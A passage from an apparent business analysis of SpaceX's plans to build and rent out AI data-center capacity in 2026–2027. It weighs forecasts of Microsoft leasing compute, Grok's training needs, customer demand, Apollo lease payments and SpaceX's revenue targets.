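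Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also forecast that Microsoft will rent 3 gigawatts from SpaceX for $150 billion a year, or $50 billion per gigawatt. They admit that this "sounds insane" but give two reasons for it. Most of the capacity Microsoft contracted for in 2026 will arrive in late 2027 or 2028, so the company needs something sooner. Microsoft would also take little long-term risk if it could cancel at 90 days' notice.

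Microsoft also has an unusual advantage because it can sell OpenAI's models without paying to train them, and since April 2026 it has not had to share 20 percent of the revenue. If the estimate of $100 billion per gigawatt is right, Microsoft could pay SpaceX's price and keep about half of that amount.

But SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft rents data centers to OpenAI for about $14 billion a year per gigawatt, less than a third of what it would pay SpaceX. Microsoft might do better to renegotiate with OpenAI and take back some of that capacity. SemiAnalysis bases its forecast on what it thinks would be profitable, and its public article contains no evidence of negotiations. If Microsoft used the 90-day exit that makes the deal safe for it, SpaceX would have $120 billion to $150 billion of data centers to fill.

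### Who would use the computing

Musk guessed in August that SpaceX would use about 10 percent of its computing to train Grok. Ten percent of 13 gigawatts is 1.3 gigawatts, which is nearly as much as SpaceX had in total in June 2026 and about the size of the training cluster planned for the middle of 2027. The rest of the computing would run Grok for users or go to other companies, which could use it to train models or serve their own customers.

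SemiAnalysis forecasts that the Grok and Cursor teams will use half of the capacity SpaceX adds in 2027, or about 5 gigawatts, for training. That is a much larger share than Musk guesses. If his guess is closer, SpaceX will have nearly 4 gigawatts more to rent out or to run Grok for its users, and it will need more demand to fill that capacity.

Known customers would use only a small part of the rest. At $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month pays for 0.7 to 1.2 gigawatts, and Google's contract covers a little over 0.2. That leaves more than 10 of the 13 gigawatts for SpaceX's own use and for customers it has not announced. According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX sells computing only three to five months before delivery, so it may not need to find those customers yet, but lenders have to decide before then whether to lend.

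### Whether demand will cover the spending

SpaceX's shares fell as much as 11 percent after its first earnings report in August, even though revenue had nearly doubled, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The shares were already below the $135 that SpaceX sold them for in June, Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported. By October, Wall Street was losing confidence in companies that rent out GPUs, 杨 wrote.

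Skeptics doubt that people would spend enough on AI to support the plan. If AI companies earned SemiAnalysis's figure of $100 billion per gigawatt on 10 new gigawatts, their customers would pay an extra $1 trillion a year. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are adding capacity at the same time, so total spending would have to grow by much more. If spending grew too little, AI companies would cut their prices to fill their GPUs and could no longer afford SpaceX's rents. SpaceX would still owe five years of payments on equipment that AI companies had rented for a few months.

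Musk replies that the memory shortage will keep prices high. He also argues that AI models are improving so quickly that even an old H100 might one day do the work of a human engineer. If so, SpaceX's GPUs would stay valuable long after it had paid for them. But the same progress could reduce demand, because customers would need fewer GPUs for each task.

Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers." He expected most of the 200 or so small GPU-rental firms to disappear or merge, and considered SpaceX safer because it also has Starlink and rockets. The Apollo notes support his view, since investors asked for more than the firms first offered. But Starlink can't pay for the plan alone. SpaceX's satellite internet business had an operating profit of $2.37 billion in the third quarter, less than the $3.2 billion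 due each quarter on the Apollo lease. Adding back depreciation, which takes no cash, would narrow the gap for this lease, but the plan needs seven such leases.

The company's revenue forecasts depend on the boom continuing. Musk expects revenue of $1 trillion in 2030, a year earlier than SpaceX had projected before its listing. SemiAnalysis forecasts $300 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2027, close to the $319 billion that Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas expected for all of 2030.

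The first test will come in December 2026, when SpaceX needs $8.3 billion of revenue to reach its target rate of $100 billion a year. Anthropic and Google should pay about $4 billion of that. If revenue from everything else only matches its monthly average in the third quarter, the total would be about $7.2 billion, which is $1.1 billion short. Growth at Starlink, Cursor and Grok could cover some of the gap, and other rental contracts could cover the rest.

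A fall in rents would probably stop SpaceX from building more data centers before it endangered the company. If the Apollo lease covers 1.4 gigawatts, the payments come to about $9 billion a year per gigawatt at first. SpaceX could still make them at the ordinary rent of $12 billion a year per gigawatt, as long as it kept the GPUs rented. But that would leave only about $3 billion per gigawatt for electricity, staff and the cost of the building, and almost nothing for the next data center.
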